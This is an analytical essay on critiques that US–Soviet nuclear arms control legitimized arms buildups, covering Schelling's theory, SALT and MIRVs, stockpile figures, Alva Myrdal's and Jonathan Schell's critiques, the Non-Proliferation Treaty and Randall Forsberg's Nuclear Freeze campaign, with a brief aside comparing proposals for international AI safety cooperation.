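# Critiques of arms control as legitimizing arms buildups

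## What arms control is and what its critics accuse it of

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. It may or may not reduce the number of weapons. American strategists worked out the idea around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both putting nuclear weapons on long-range missiles. The two governments then practised it through a series of treaties that ran from 1963 until February 2026. The treaties had critics throughout. Peace activists and scholars on the left said that the agreements managed the nuclear arms race and made it respectable. Some strategists on the right thought the agreements achieved very little.

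### A definition that leaves room for more weapons

The standard definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They began by observing that military rivals always share some interests, because some outcomes would be bad for both. Michael Krepon, a historian of the field, quotes their three aims in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009): avoiding "a war that neither side wants", making the competition in weapons cheaper and less dangerous, and limiting the scope and destructiveness of any war that did occur. Krepon also quotes other definitions from the same period. Robert Bowie of Harvard included any agreement among several powers to regulate some part of their military capability. Henry Kissinger, then also at Harvard, wanted an equilibrium between the two sides' retaliatory forces and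 thought both sides should try to make those forces invulnerable. Under all of these definitions, arms control can succeed without reducing weapons.

Disarmament means reducing weapons towards zero as a goal in itself. Schelling carefully distinguished arms control from disarmament in his essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He wrote that it could be an open question whether rivals should negotiate for "more arms, less arms, different kinds of arms", and that arms control might cost more money, whereas people expected disarmament to save it.

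One of Schelling's examples was the missile submarine. An enemy could not easily find and destroy it in a surprise attack, so its commanders had no need to fire at the first ambiguous warning. Submarine missiles of the time also had smaller and possibly less accurate warheads than missiles on land, so they posed less of a threat to the other side's missiles but could still retaliate. If the United States and the Soviet Union both built more of these submarines, both would have less reason to shoot first, even though a supporter of disarmament would count the extra warheads as a failure. Schelling added that the other side had to understand the purpose, or the programme would look like any other buildup. He also conceded that weapons "can rarely be classified indisputably as first-strike or second-strike weapons", which leaves governments free to describe their own new weapons as the stabilizing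 kind.

Schelling also noticed that the most frequent argument for limited agreements, and perhaps the most persuasive, was that they were steps towards disarmament. He thought this fitted badly with measures meant to preserve a nuclear striking force. Yet Jerome Wiesner wrote in the foreword to the same issue of Daedalus that the most important task was to find "the means of halting the arms race". Supporters were therefore offering the public an end to the arms race while the theorists designed a safer version of it, and much of the left's later criticism starts from this discrepancy.

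### What the treaties counted

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and a delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to the target. A missile is fired from a launcher, which can be an underground silo, a mobile platform or a submarine tube. The first American and Soviet limits on offensive weapons, in 1972, applied to missile launchers, just as the number of launchers was ceasing to be a good guide to the number of warheads.

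The reason was MIRV, short for "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle", which puts several warheads on one missile and sends each to its own target. According to the force histories that Norris and Cochran (1997) compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos in 1967, each with one warhead. In July 1975 it still had 1,000, but 550 of them were a new model with up to three warheads, so together they held up to 2,100. The heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-18, eventually carried up to ten warheads.

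MIRVs also made it easier to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they are used, an ability called counterforce. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice what it has, so an attack makes no sense. With ten warheads per missile, it needs only 200 and keeps 800 in reserve. Both sides know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles and to suspect that the other is thinking the same.

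*Negotiating Primacy*, a Texas National Security Review article on the arms talks of the 1980s, divides strategic stability into crisis stability, where neither side has much incentive to strike first when tension is high, and arms-race stability, where neither has much incentive to build competitively. In his 1960 essay, Schelling observed that weapons fit only for punishing civilians "acquire virtue" because they tempt nobody to strike first, whereas accurate weapons aimed at missiles are dangerous. Limiting the number of weapons does not necessarily increase stability. The 1972 agreement capped launchers but not MIRVs, which held down the number of targets while the number of warheads available to hit them grew. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Schelling himself recognized that this reduced stability.

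### The agreements and the stockpiles

The table lists the main agreements alongside the two countries' total stockpiles. The figures up to 2015 come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, whose American numbers match the official ones in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The figures for early 2026 are estimates from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running tally.

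| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | Main agreements since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty. 1972: SALT I, comprising the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim cap on missile launchers |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 1979: SALT II, which the US Senate never approved |
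| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 1987: INF Treaty, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. 1991: START I, the first large cut in long-range weapons |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 2002: Moscow Treaty |
| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 | 2010: New START |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | None; New START expires on 5 February 2026 |

The Soviet figures are less certain than the American ones because the Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces. A yearly series by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, shows the Soviet total peaking at 45,000 in 1986.

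Critics who argue that arms control accompanied a buildup can cite the Soviet stockpile, which grew more than sixfold between 1965 and 1985. But the American total peaked at 31,255 in 1967, before there was any limit on offensive weapons, and was lower in 1985 than in 1972. "Buildup" can also mean growth in what weapons can do, and in the later 1970s American missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads even as the total stockpile shrank.

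Stockpile totals are also a poor measure of what the treaties covered. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the agreements did not require anyone to destroy warheads and ignored both short-range weapons and warheads in storage. Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet Union had about 2,550 warheads in 1972, 7,500 in 1980 and 11,500 in 1989 for the long-range forces covered by the SALT talks.

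The cuts since then are just as hard to attribute. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit them to a series of bilateral agreements. Kristensen and colleagues object to officials who credit recent treaties, because the vast majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s. START I could explain some of that reduction, but the largest one-year fall in the American stockpile, 5,300 warheads, came between September 1991 and September 1992, more than two years before the treaty entered into force. That fall followed President George H. W. Bush's announcement, made outside any treaty, that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. A defender of arms control can reply that Bush would hardly have done that without the negotiations of the preceding years, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

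New START ended without a successor. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, but the United States had not responded by the time it expired. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons.

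### Four claims, and Gray's different complaint

The accusation that arms control legitimizes buildups combines four claims. Each needs different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The most serious accusation is that agreements caused states to build weapons they would otherwise not have built. This could happen if a treaty's ceiling, the maximum number it permits, becomes a target that each military feels entitled to reach. A government can also fund a weapon as a bargaining chip to trade away in negotiations, and then fail to trade it. Or a president may have to promise new weapons or budgets to domestic opponents whose consent the treaty needs. Proving any of this requires an estimate of what the state would have built with no agreement, and such estimates are always open to dispute. SALT I permitted the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972, but that growth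 alone does not prove that the agreement caused it.

A more modest accusation is that officials already wanted the weapons and arms control gave them cover. This can be tested largely with documents, and *Negotiating Primacy* supplies some. Facing opposition in Congress, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations presented new nuclear weapons as stabilizing because they would survive an attack, and played down or left out their counterforce abilities. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, defended the MX in this way. The MX missile carried up to ten warheads and was accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. Brown's case for it rested partly on a plan to base it where it could survive. In the end the United States deployed 50 of them in Wyoming without the survivable basing, in the same sort of silo as the older Minuteman missiles they replaced. The Reagan administration made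 that decision, so it is not evidence that Brown argued in bad faith, but it does suggest that officials were little bound by the stabilizing argument once the programme existed.

Critics on the left also say that agreements calmed the public pressure that might have stopped the arms race. The obvious example is the 1963 test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing but moved their tests underground, as Kristensen notes in a survey of nuclear testing, and the radioactive fallout that had alarmed so many people largely went away. One can show that protest faded after an agreement, and perhaps because of it, but it is much harder to show that continued protest would have stopped the weapons.

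The fourth claim is that agreements made it seem proper for some states to possess nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main example, since it recognizes five nuclear powers while all its other members promise never to acquire the bomb. This claim does not depend on the size of anyone's arsenal. The Department of Energy reported a stockpile of 3,748 warheads in 2023, 88 percent below the peak, and linked its openness about the number to commitments under the treaty. A critic would answer that presenting the stockpile this way makes owning 3,748 warheads look responsible. But the treaty also obliges its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and critics can hold the nuclear powers to that obligation. Kristensen and colleagues do so when they write that plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely conflict with the treaty's "objective and spirit".

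The claims about causation and cover can conflict. If the Pentagon already wanted a missile and could have had it without a treaty, the treaty did not cause it. Critics can still make both charges if they apply them to different weapons, or if they show that a programme would not have gone ahead without the cover.

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued instead that agreements have no effect of their own, because the rivals who most need arms control are the least able to agree on it. He called this the arms control paradox. If he is right, arms control neither prevented a buildup nor caused one. Bernard Brodie, one of the first American theorists of nuclear strategy, had partly anticipated this view in 1976. According to Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Brodie thought the probability of a superpower war was "extremely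 low" and that arms control could not do much about it. But he accepted that arms control could save money, one of Schelling and Halperin's three aims, and gave the ABM Treaty as his example.

The dispute has returned because some writers on artificial intelligence propose that rival states cooperate on safety (preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control) while they keep competing to build more capable systems. Like the nuclear treaties, this arrangement would be meant to make a race less dangerous without ending it, so it raises the same questions about causation, cover, public pressure and legitimacy.

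## The disarmament advocates' case that arms control managed the arms race

Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973, made one of the fullest versions of the left's accusation. She also served in the Swedish cabinet and shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), subtitled *How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race*, she argued that the two superpowers used negotiations to keep competing on terms that suited them both. The title is bitter because, as Kaldor (2026) explains in *The relevance of Alva Myrdal to our current conundrum*, Myrdal thought the superpowers were playing a game in which other countries' survival was at stake.

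### Myrdal's argument

Myrdal started from the claim that both superpowers had enough nuclear weapons by about 1960. Her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (Myrdal, 1982), repeated some figures from the book. General Maxwell Taylor had advised John F. Kennedy that 100 to 200 long-range missiles would be enough, and later experts mostly settled on about 400. The American Minuteman force alone grew to more than twice that, so if 400 were enough to deter an attack, the rest must have served some other purpose.

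Whether 400 were enough depends on what they were for. American governments had also promised to use nuclear weapons to defend West Germany and other allies, and that promise was harder to make believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack on New York. In *What History Can Teach*, a historian's account of why the superpowers negotiated, Cameron (2020) finds that successive administrations thought they needed a visible technological lead to keep their allies' confidence, though they recognized that the lead might be worth more as a symbol than in a war. Myrdal therefore had a good case that much of the buildup added little to deterrence in the narrow sense, but she was too quick to conclude that it had no purpose.

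Myrdal then argued that the superpowers, although rivals, had a common interest in staying far ahead of everyone else. In *New Roads to Disarmament*, a paper she presented in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb, Myrdal (1967) wrote that an agreement could strengthen or weaken the competition between the superpowers, and could separately strengthen or weaken their joint monopoly over other states. Two governments that distrusted each other completely could still agree to protect the monopoly. Kaldor recalls Myrdal's image of two Vikings bound together by a belt and destined to fight a duel. The argument does not require a secret plot, which would be hard to reconcile with Myrdal's suspicion that the military establishment on each side was trying to get decisively ahead of the other.

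She disliked the term "arms control". A footnote to the 1967 paper says it should "definitely be outlawed" because it insinuates that somebody is exercising control.

Her main evidence that the superpowers chose agreements that required little sacrifice was the agenda at Geneva. In 1967 negotiators there were discussing four proposals, each of which would freeze one part of the nuclear competition.

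| Proposal | What it would freeze | What it asked of the superpowers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-proliferation treaty | The number of nuclear states | Nothing that limited their own arsenals | Opened for signature in 1968 |
| Complete test ban | The quality of nuclear weapons | An end to underground tests | Completed in 1996; the US Senate rejected it |
| Cut-off of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs | The quantity of nuclear weapons | An end to production for weapons | No treaty |
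| Limits on delivery vehicles and missile defences | Long-range forces on both sides | A halt to new deployments | SALT I in 1972 |

Myrdal pointed out that the nuclear powers were actively promoting only the first proposal, the only one that did not require them to renounce anything. She called their choice "a riddle". The cut-off should have been easy, since both had far more weapons than they could use and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had a suitable inspection system. By 1976 she had concluded that the superpowers preferred half-measures because these gave an impression of progress and left the competition intact.

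The last row of the table somewhat weakens her argument. In 1967 she had listed a halt to missile defences among the things that the superpowers were failing to do, and she saw their new deployments as a possible "point of no return". Five years later the ABM Treaty restricted each side to two sites, which was a real restraint on a programme that both governments had begun. The launcher limits in the other half of SALT I support her argument much better, because they did not restrict MIRVs. According to the Kirkus review of *The Game of Disarmament*, she described SALT I as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race", which is a fair description of the launcher limits but not of the ABM Treaty.

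Myrdal also objected to how the superpowers negotiated. They had spent nine months of 1967 consulting privately with their European allies while the other delegations waited. An American report, quoted by the historian Jonathan Hunt in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, edited by Lottaz and Iwama (2024), supports her view of the attitude behind this. In it, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, complained that other countries were playing the superpowers off against each other and said that if the two of them agreed, everybody else "would have no choice but to fall in line".

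Smaller states did have some influence, and Sweden had more than most. Thomas Jonter, in the same volume, credits Swedish mediation with helping to make the 1963 test ban possible. Sweden's authority in these talks came partly from its own nuclear weapons programme, which had trained the scientists who advised Myrdal's delegation. Myrdal and the foreign minister, Torsten Nilsson, warned more than once that Sweden might build a bomb if the nuclear powers accepted no limits. In a 1966 speech reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, she imagined an eleventh commandment against carrying nuclear weapons and asked "why should it only be valid for some?", a good question that her government was also using to bargain.

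### Alliances, publics and the sources of the race

Myrdal was working within an established literature. The notes to one of the book's chapters, *Stemming the conventional arms race* (Myrdal, 1976), cite Philip Noel-Baker's *The Arms Race* (1958), Richard Barnet's *The Economy of Death* (1969) and an article by the German political scientist Dieter Senghaas titled "Arms Race by Arms Control". Other critics attributed the arms race to different causes, and so had different reasons for doubting that treaties would end it.

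Kaldor, who began her career under Myrdal at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, developed the idea of a joint enterprise in *The Imaginary War*. She argued that deterrence kept the idea of war alive through exercises, nuclear scares and spy stories. The permanent threat justified Soviet domination of central Europe and American leadership of western Europe, so each superpower needed the other as an enemy. On this view, a treaty that makes the confrontation safer also makes it easier to sustain. Kaldor concluded that western peace movements could challenge the Cold War only by working with human rights groups in the east, because a campaign against one side's weapons left the joint enterprise intact.

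It is hard to say what evidence would refute this theory, but part of it is supported by Cameron, a historian who thinks well of arms control. He describes how both superpowers faced restless allies and discontented publics in the late 1960s, and he treats SALT I partly as a response. Richard Nixon's missile defence programme had survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. Nixon needed to show that his policy of peace was producing results, and an agreement with Moscow showed this.

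During the 1972 presidential campaign, an article in The New York Review of Books made a more practical complaint. It described Nixon's policy as further escalation "under cover of the SALT accords" and said his opponent, George McGovern, offered only a moderate cut in the Pentagon's budget. Both candidates accepted the American commitments overseas that, in the article's view, drove military spending. Considerable evidence supports the charge that the accords provided cover. While Nixon was telling Congress that they limited a "wasteful and dangerous" arms race, his administration was pursuing the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and studies for the MX. But Congress knew about these programmes and debated them, so the accords provided cover by making them easier to accept.

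### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower bargain

The charge of collusion is easiest to test on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the superpowers wrote most of it together and historians have studied how. In Article VI, the disarmament clause, every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament under international control. The article names no specific measure and sets no deadline for disarmament. Cameron notes that it obliges governments to pursue negotiations but does not mention concluding them.

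Even this was more than the superpowers had first offered, as the drafting history in Lottaz and Iwama's volume shows. Since 1965 Myrdal had been asking for the treaty to come as a package with a complete test ban and a cut-off. The superpowers' draft of August 1967 contained neither, and it mentioned disarmament negotiations only as an aspiration. In September the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed moving that language into the body of the treaty, where it would bind the parties, though he admitted that it would still be "an imperfect obligation". The following May, García Robles tried to extend the article to the "manufacture and perfection" of existing weapons. The superpowers refused, since that would have been close to a freeze, and instead announced that they would soon begin the talks that became SALT.

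The treaty also affirms the non-nuclear states' right to civilian nuclear technology and encourages others to share it, protects their freedom to set up regional nuclear-free zones, and provides for conferences to review how it is working. It promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some governments then expected to use for digging harbours and canals. It does not require international inspection of the nuclear powers' own civilian plants, which Myrdal had wanted, or include a promise that nuclear powers would never attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons.

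India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, argued in 1965 that a treaty against proliferation should apply first to the countries that were already proliferating by expanding their own arsenals. Indian and Brazilian diplomats called this growth "vertical proliferation". India never signed the treaty that resulted from the negotiations.

Cameron's research largely confirms what Myrdal suspected about motives. He concludes that the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I were in large part attempts by both superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. After China tested a bomb in October 1964, an American government committee warned that further proliferation would reduce Washington's influence in Asia, the Middle East and eventually Europe. Moscow had similar worries, above all about West Germany. The two governments then compromised. Washington let its plan for a jointly crewed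 NATO nuclear fleet lapse, and Moscow stopped insisting on wording that would have banned existing arrangements under which allied forces trained to deliver American weapons. Cameron quotes the theorist Hedley Bull, who observed at the time that such agreements served a joint interest in "the existing distribution of power".

But Cameron also thinks the bargain made war less likely. If more states had acquired nuclear weapons, a regional conflict could have become nuclear and drawn in the superpowers on opposite sides. He cites Matthew Harries's finding that a decisive number of non-nuclear states did not think disarmament was worth losing the security the treaty offered them. A French diplomat who watched the final debate said that most non-nuclear countries could not build a bomb anyway and liked the idea that their neighbours wouldn't either. The UN General Assembly commended the treaty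 by 94 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

The superpowers did collude, in that they settled the main terms between themselves to protect a position they shared. Myrdal's picture of a game played against the rest of the world is less accurate, because many other countries wanted the treaty's central provision. She partly conceded this in 1967, when she wrote that the treaty would probably reduce tension in some regions and between the superpowers, but would also increase distrust between them and everyone else.

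The treaty may also have given Washington an extra reason to improve its weapons. Cameron argues that new American nuclear capabilities reassured allies such as West Germany and so reduced their interest in building a bomb. The United States had promised to defend those allies long before the treaty, so it is hard to say how much the treaty added. Still, Cameron's argument gives Myrdal's critique a mechanism that it lacked in her 1967 paper, where she warned only that an agreement that left the superpowers "unhampered" would tempt them to begin a new phase of the race.

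In April 1968 Myrdal called Article VI a "promissory note" and suggested that failure to honour it could void the contract. When Sweden's parliament debated ratification in December 1969, the Liberals' parliamentary leader, Hans Lindblad, moved that Sweden leave the treaty unless the nuclear powers clarified their disarmament plans at the first review conference. Parliament rejected this motion and a similar one from the Conservatives, and Sweden ratified in January 1970. Myrdal herself had asked for a united vote for ratification. Sweden was safer inside the treaty even if the superpowers did not disarm, as they presumably knew.

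### Schell's attack and the Arms Control Association's reply

By 2000 the Cold War was over, but the nuclear powers still had thousands of weapons. That autumn Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, published "The Folly of Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes negotiated limits, answered him in *The Folly of Disparaging Arms Control* (2000). According to this reply, Schell compared arms control to the appeasement of the 1930s and argued that it encouraged proliferation and blocked abolition by accepting nuclear deterrence and a separate class of states entitled to practise it. He blamed the lack of any timetable for reaching zero on an American wish to keep nuclear weapons forever, and he proposed that a presidential candidate make abolition the central issue of a campaign.

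The Association replied that Schell had ignored a decade of results. START I had cut deployed long-range warheads by almost half, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had become permanent in 1995, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had entered into force. These results show that arms control had not simply failed. The Association was also right that Schell's political plan was weak, given how little American voters then cared about the subject. His fears about proliferation also look exaggerated, because only North Korea has joined the nuclear states since he wrote.

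The reply is much less convincing on deterrence. If some governments say they need nuclear weapons to be safe, others can say the same, and the Association offered no reason why they shouldn't. It pointed out that every American president since the Second World War had endorsed abolition as an ultimate goal, and that the five recognized nuclear powers had just made an "unequivocal" commitment to eliminate their arsenals. A critic in Myrdal's tradition would take those declarations as support for the critique, since governments had been making them for decades while they modernized their forces.

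The Association also predicted that each successful step would build confidence in lower levels of weapons, until abolition became "an attainable objective". The arsenals did go on shrinking, but START III, which the Association was counting on, never materialized, the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START has now lapsed. Successful steps evidently did not build enough confidence to survive worsening political relations. The Association had allowed for this when it wrote that the pace would depend on how those relations evolved.

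### Whether general disarmament was ever available

Both superpowers, accused of using arms control to avoid disarming, had submitted formal plans for general and complete disarmament. Under these plans, national armies would disappear and a United Nations force would keep the peace. The Americans wanted the UN to have standing troops of its own, while the Soviet Union wanted it to call on contingents from member states. Myrdal thought a diplomat could easily draft a compromise. She believed the real obstacle was that neither government was prepared to give up its superior status. She placed general disarmament in "the most distant future" and called world federation "utterly unrealistic".

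Lottaz and Iwama, in the introduction to their volume, go further and say that no state has ever voluntarily given up a military technology without replacing it with something more potent. That is too strong, because the Chemical Weapons Convention committed its members to destroy a whole class of weapons without providing for a more powerful substitute. However, no state ever based its alliances or its claim to be a superpower on chemical weapons.

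Myrdal's case is stronger if the treaties the superpowers signed are compared with the other proposals under negotiation in Geneva, because it then doesn't depend on general disarmament. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Alva Myrdal, Research, and Nuclear Disarmament* stresses that she wanted achievable goals and had little patience with slogans, even those of her allies in the peace movement. A cut-off would have been simple to verify by the standards of the time. A complete test ban was harder because the superpowers disagreed about inspection, but Sweden was building a seismic station to show that outsiders could detect underground explosions. These measures were technically feasible in a way that general disarmament was not. Nobody can show that they were politically feasible, and Myrdal's own theory of what the superpowers wanted implies that they weren't.

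A cut-off and a test ban are arms control by Schelling and Halperin's definition, so her critique was really a call for a more demanding kind of arms control. She needed some force that could make the superpowers accept it. In 1967 she looked to the non-aligned governments and to a gradual easing of tension. By 1982 she had more faith in the protest movements in western Europe and the United States, and she endorsed a freeze on all sorts of weapons systems as the first step.

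## The Nuclear Freeze campaign against the arms control experts

In 1982 Myrdal put her hopes in an American protest movement, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Its founder, Randall Forsberg, was an American married to a Swede who had learned about arms control in Stockholm, where she took a temporary job as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1968. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, she recalled her surprise that everything she typed was public and that the negotiators were making no serious effort to reverse the arms race. She said Myrdal was right to call it a game. Evangelista and Crawford's introduction to Forsberg's *Toward a Theory of Peace* describes how she became one of the institute's main researchers on nuclear forces, studied defence policy at the Massachusetts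 Institute of Technology and then founded a small research institute near Boston.

### The Call to Halt

In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three religious peace groups published "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a four-page statement she had drafted. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 chapter that sets out both sides of the debate, describes the proposal as Forsberg later elaborated it. Both countries would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, conducting nuclear tests and assembling warheads. They would also stop testing, building and deploying nuclear missiles, and add no more nuclear bombers. They could repair their existing weapons, or replace them with identical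 ones, until a later agreement removed them. New submarines could replace old ones if they carried existing missiles. The freeze did not cover ordinary air defences or anti-submarine forces, and it left missile defences to the ABM Treaty.

Myrdal had wanted to attach two of the measures in this list, the test ban and the cut-off, to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Forsberg added a halt to missiles and bombers, and proposed stopping everything at once.

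The peace groups she approached were already calling for an American moratorium on new nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes her telling them in December 1979 that if they made the demand bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She did not support unilateral disarmament herself, and she thought Japan and West Germany might rearm if the United States alone cut its forces.

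In a 1988 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, she traced her preference for a halt over a ceiling to June 1970. The SALT I negotiators were then discussing a ban on missile defences, but that month the United States began deploying MIRVs, which it had justified as a way to get through Soviet defences. By her figures, this would raise the number of American warheads facing the Soviet Union from 2,000 to 5,000. Without defences to overcome, she saw no need for the extra warheads except to attack military targets, and planners can always find more of those. The Nixon administration went ahead even though the Senate had voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for an immediate halt to deployment on both sides, as the chairman reminded witnesses at the Federation of American Scientists' *Hearings* (1982), two days of expert testimony on the freeze.

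A ceiling on launchers could not have stopped this, because the new missiles went into the old silos. SALT II did limit MIRVs, but Forsberg said that it "fitted like a glove around a continued arms race", since both sides could still build every new weapon they had planned. A complete halt would leave no permitted type of weapon to spend the money on instead, and negotiators would not have to define what each side could still build. If nobody can test missiles, each military should also gradually lose confidence in its ability to carry out a disarming first strike, which requires nearly every weapon to work, whereas retaliation against cities requires far fewer.

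### What Forsberg said about the profession

Forsberg told WGBH that "there's a myth about arms control, that it's intended to lead to disarmament". In her view, the actual aim was "keeping the two sides talking while they continue the arms race". She said arms control "is designed to make the world safe for an arms race". When politicians said that negotiations would reduce the risk of war, the public took them to mean that there would be fewer weapons, but the experts meant that an arms race would be less dangerous if the two sides kept talking.

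She supported this by imagining members of the arms control community being asked what the world would look like in twenty years if their best hopes came true. She predicted that they would describe bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, all regularly modernized, much as in 1988. She thought that "the liberal arms control community has been co-opted." In her view, it criticized particular weapons but shared the government's belief that nuclear weapons had to make up for Soviet strength in tanks and troops.

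Much of this is a hostile paraphrase of what Schelling had openly proposed in 1960. She was right that arms control had been presented to the public as something else. But she went too far in saying that weapons technology had never moved towards making forces harder to destroy, because the missile submarine did make them harder to destroy. She was also too dismissive of the ABM Treaty. She said it banned a system that didn't work and that people didn't want, yet she also said that without it the United States could have spent billions deploying one. Preventing that spending makes the treaty worth having, even if it achieves nothing else.

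### The size of the campaign

The movement began before Ronald Reagan was elected. In the American Archive's *Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987*, Kehler says organizing for a referendum in western Massachusetts began in January 1980. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in *The Freeze Movement versus Reagan*, an account from the left, think the turning point was the Senate Armed Services Committee's vote against SALT II in late 1979. Forsberg, too, thought it absurd that such a weak treaty could meet so much resistance, and concluded that arms control needed a popular movement behind it.

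In 1981 the proposal reached the New England town meetings, and Arnie Alpert, in *Interview with Arnie Alpert, 1987*, remembers 15 or 18 towns in Vermont and three in New Hampshire voting for it. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 percent of Americans in favour of a verifiable freeze by both sides and 18 percent against. The main votes, as the National Academies record them, were these:

| Date | Vote | Result |
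| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1980 | Ballot question in state senate districts of western Massachusetts | Passed |
| 5 August 1982 | US House of Representatives: a freeze followed by reductions | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
| November 1982 | Freeze questions on 28 state and local ballots | Passed on 25 |
| 4 May 1983 | US House: a heavily amended freeze resolution | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | US Senate: a motion to set the freeze aside | Carried, 58 to 40 |

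None of the congressional resolutions would have bound the president. Evangelista and Crawford write in *Toward a Theory of Peace* that the freeze was on the ballot in 25 states. That is hard to reconcile with these figures or with Forsberg's statement that ten states held statewide votes, so ten is the safer number. Feiveson and von Hippel write in *The freeze and the counterforce race* (1983) that the states and cities that passed freeze measures in 1982 held a third of the country's population.

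Other figures for the campaign are also uncertain. Evangelista and Crawford put the rally in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982 at up to a million people. Forsberg said half a million in one interview and a million in the other. Evangelista and Crawford also credit the campaign with about 5,000 local freeze organizations. Forsberg's directory listed 5,000 groups in 1986, but it covered peace groups of every kind. She said that each had ten or twenty members, so the active membership was perhaps 50,000 to 100,000. That is small compared with the support shown in polls, but the number of groups had grown from a few hundred in the late 1970s.

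### The experts' objections

Arms control experts were divided over the freeze. Paul Warnke, Jimmy Carter's former chief SALT negotiator, told the Federation of American Scientists that he completely supported a freeze and called it "the logical goal of strategic arms limitation talks". Other supporters of SALT endorsed it only as a way to put pressure on Reagan. Some opposed it because they thought it would take years to negotiate and distract from SALT II, which was already signed.

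The Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a ban on making warheads or small missiles, and that an open society would keep the agreement while the Soviet Union might not. Forsberg's side replied that a complete ban is easier to check than a partial one, because inspectors and satellites don't have to count what leaves a factory if nothing should be leaving it. Plants that produce plutonium and enriched uranium are large, and American intelligence already watched the Soviet ones. Cheating would also gain little, because a few secret warheads would add little to the 20,000 to 30,000 that each side already had.

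Carl Duckett, a former head of science and technology at the Central Intelligence Agency, questioned this argument at the hearing. He told Forsberg that the United States had no clear idea how much weapons material the Soviet Union had already made. He also worried that a country could develop a better guidance system in its space programme and fit it to missiles within months of leaving the agreement. Forsberg answered that she wanted the freeze to last only five or ten years while the two sides negotiated reductions, and that small secret upgrades were no reason to allow entirely new weapons. Duckett was fairly comfortable with five years. He said he was very confident of detecting any significant change in Soviet missiles over that period, but not over a much longer one.

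Warnke agreed that a total ban on flight tests would be easier to monitor than one with exceptions, but thought a ban on production would need inspectors inside the factories. The physicist Richard Garwin doubted that either side could rely on submarine missiles without occasionally test-firing one. He estimated that the technical studies for a comprehensive freeze would take two years. Aircraft and cruise missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons were an even harder problem, and one suggestion from the freeze side was to leave them out and control only their warheads.

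The objection is therefore strong against the complete freeze but much weaker against its main parts. Garwin said that, given the political will, the two governments could bring SALT II, a test ban and a cut-off into force within months. But a package of separate agreements with exceptions would have lost some of the simplicity that attracted Forsberg to the freeze.

Warnke's testimony also suggests that verification was not always the real obstacle. Asked why the Carter administration had never proposed a cut-off, he said there was no consensus for it and the discussion never got as far as verification. He thought part of the problem was support for the cruise missile programme, since a country that wanted thousands of new warheads could not stop making the material for them. This partly answers Myrdal's riddle about why the superpowers neglected such an easy measure.

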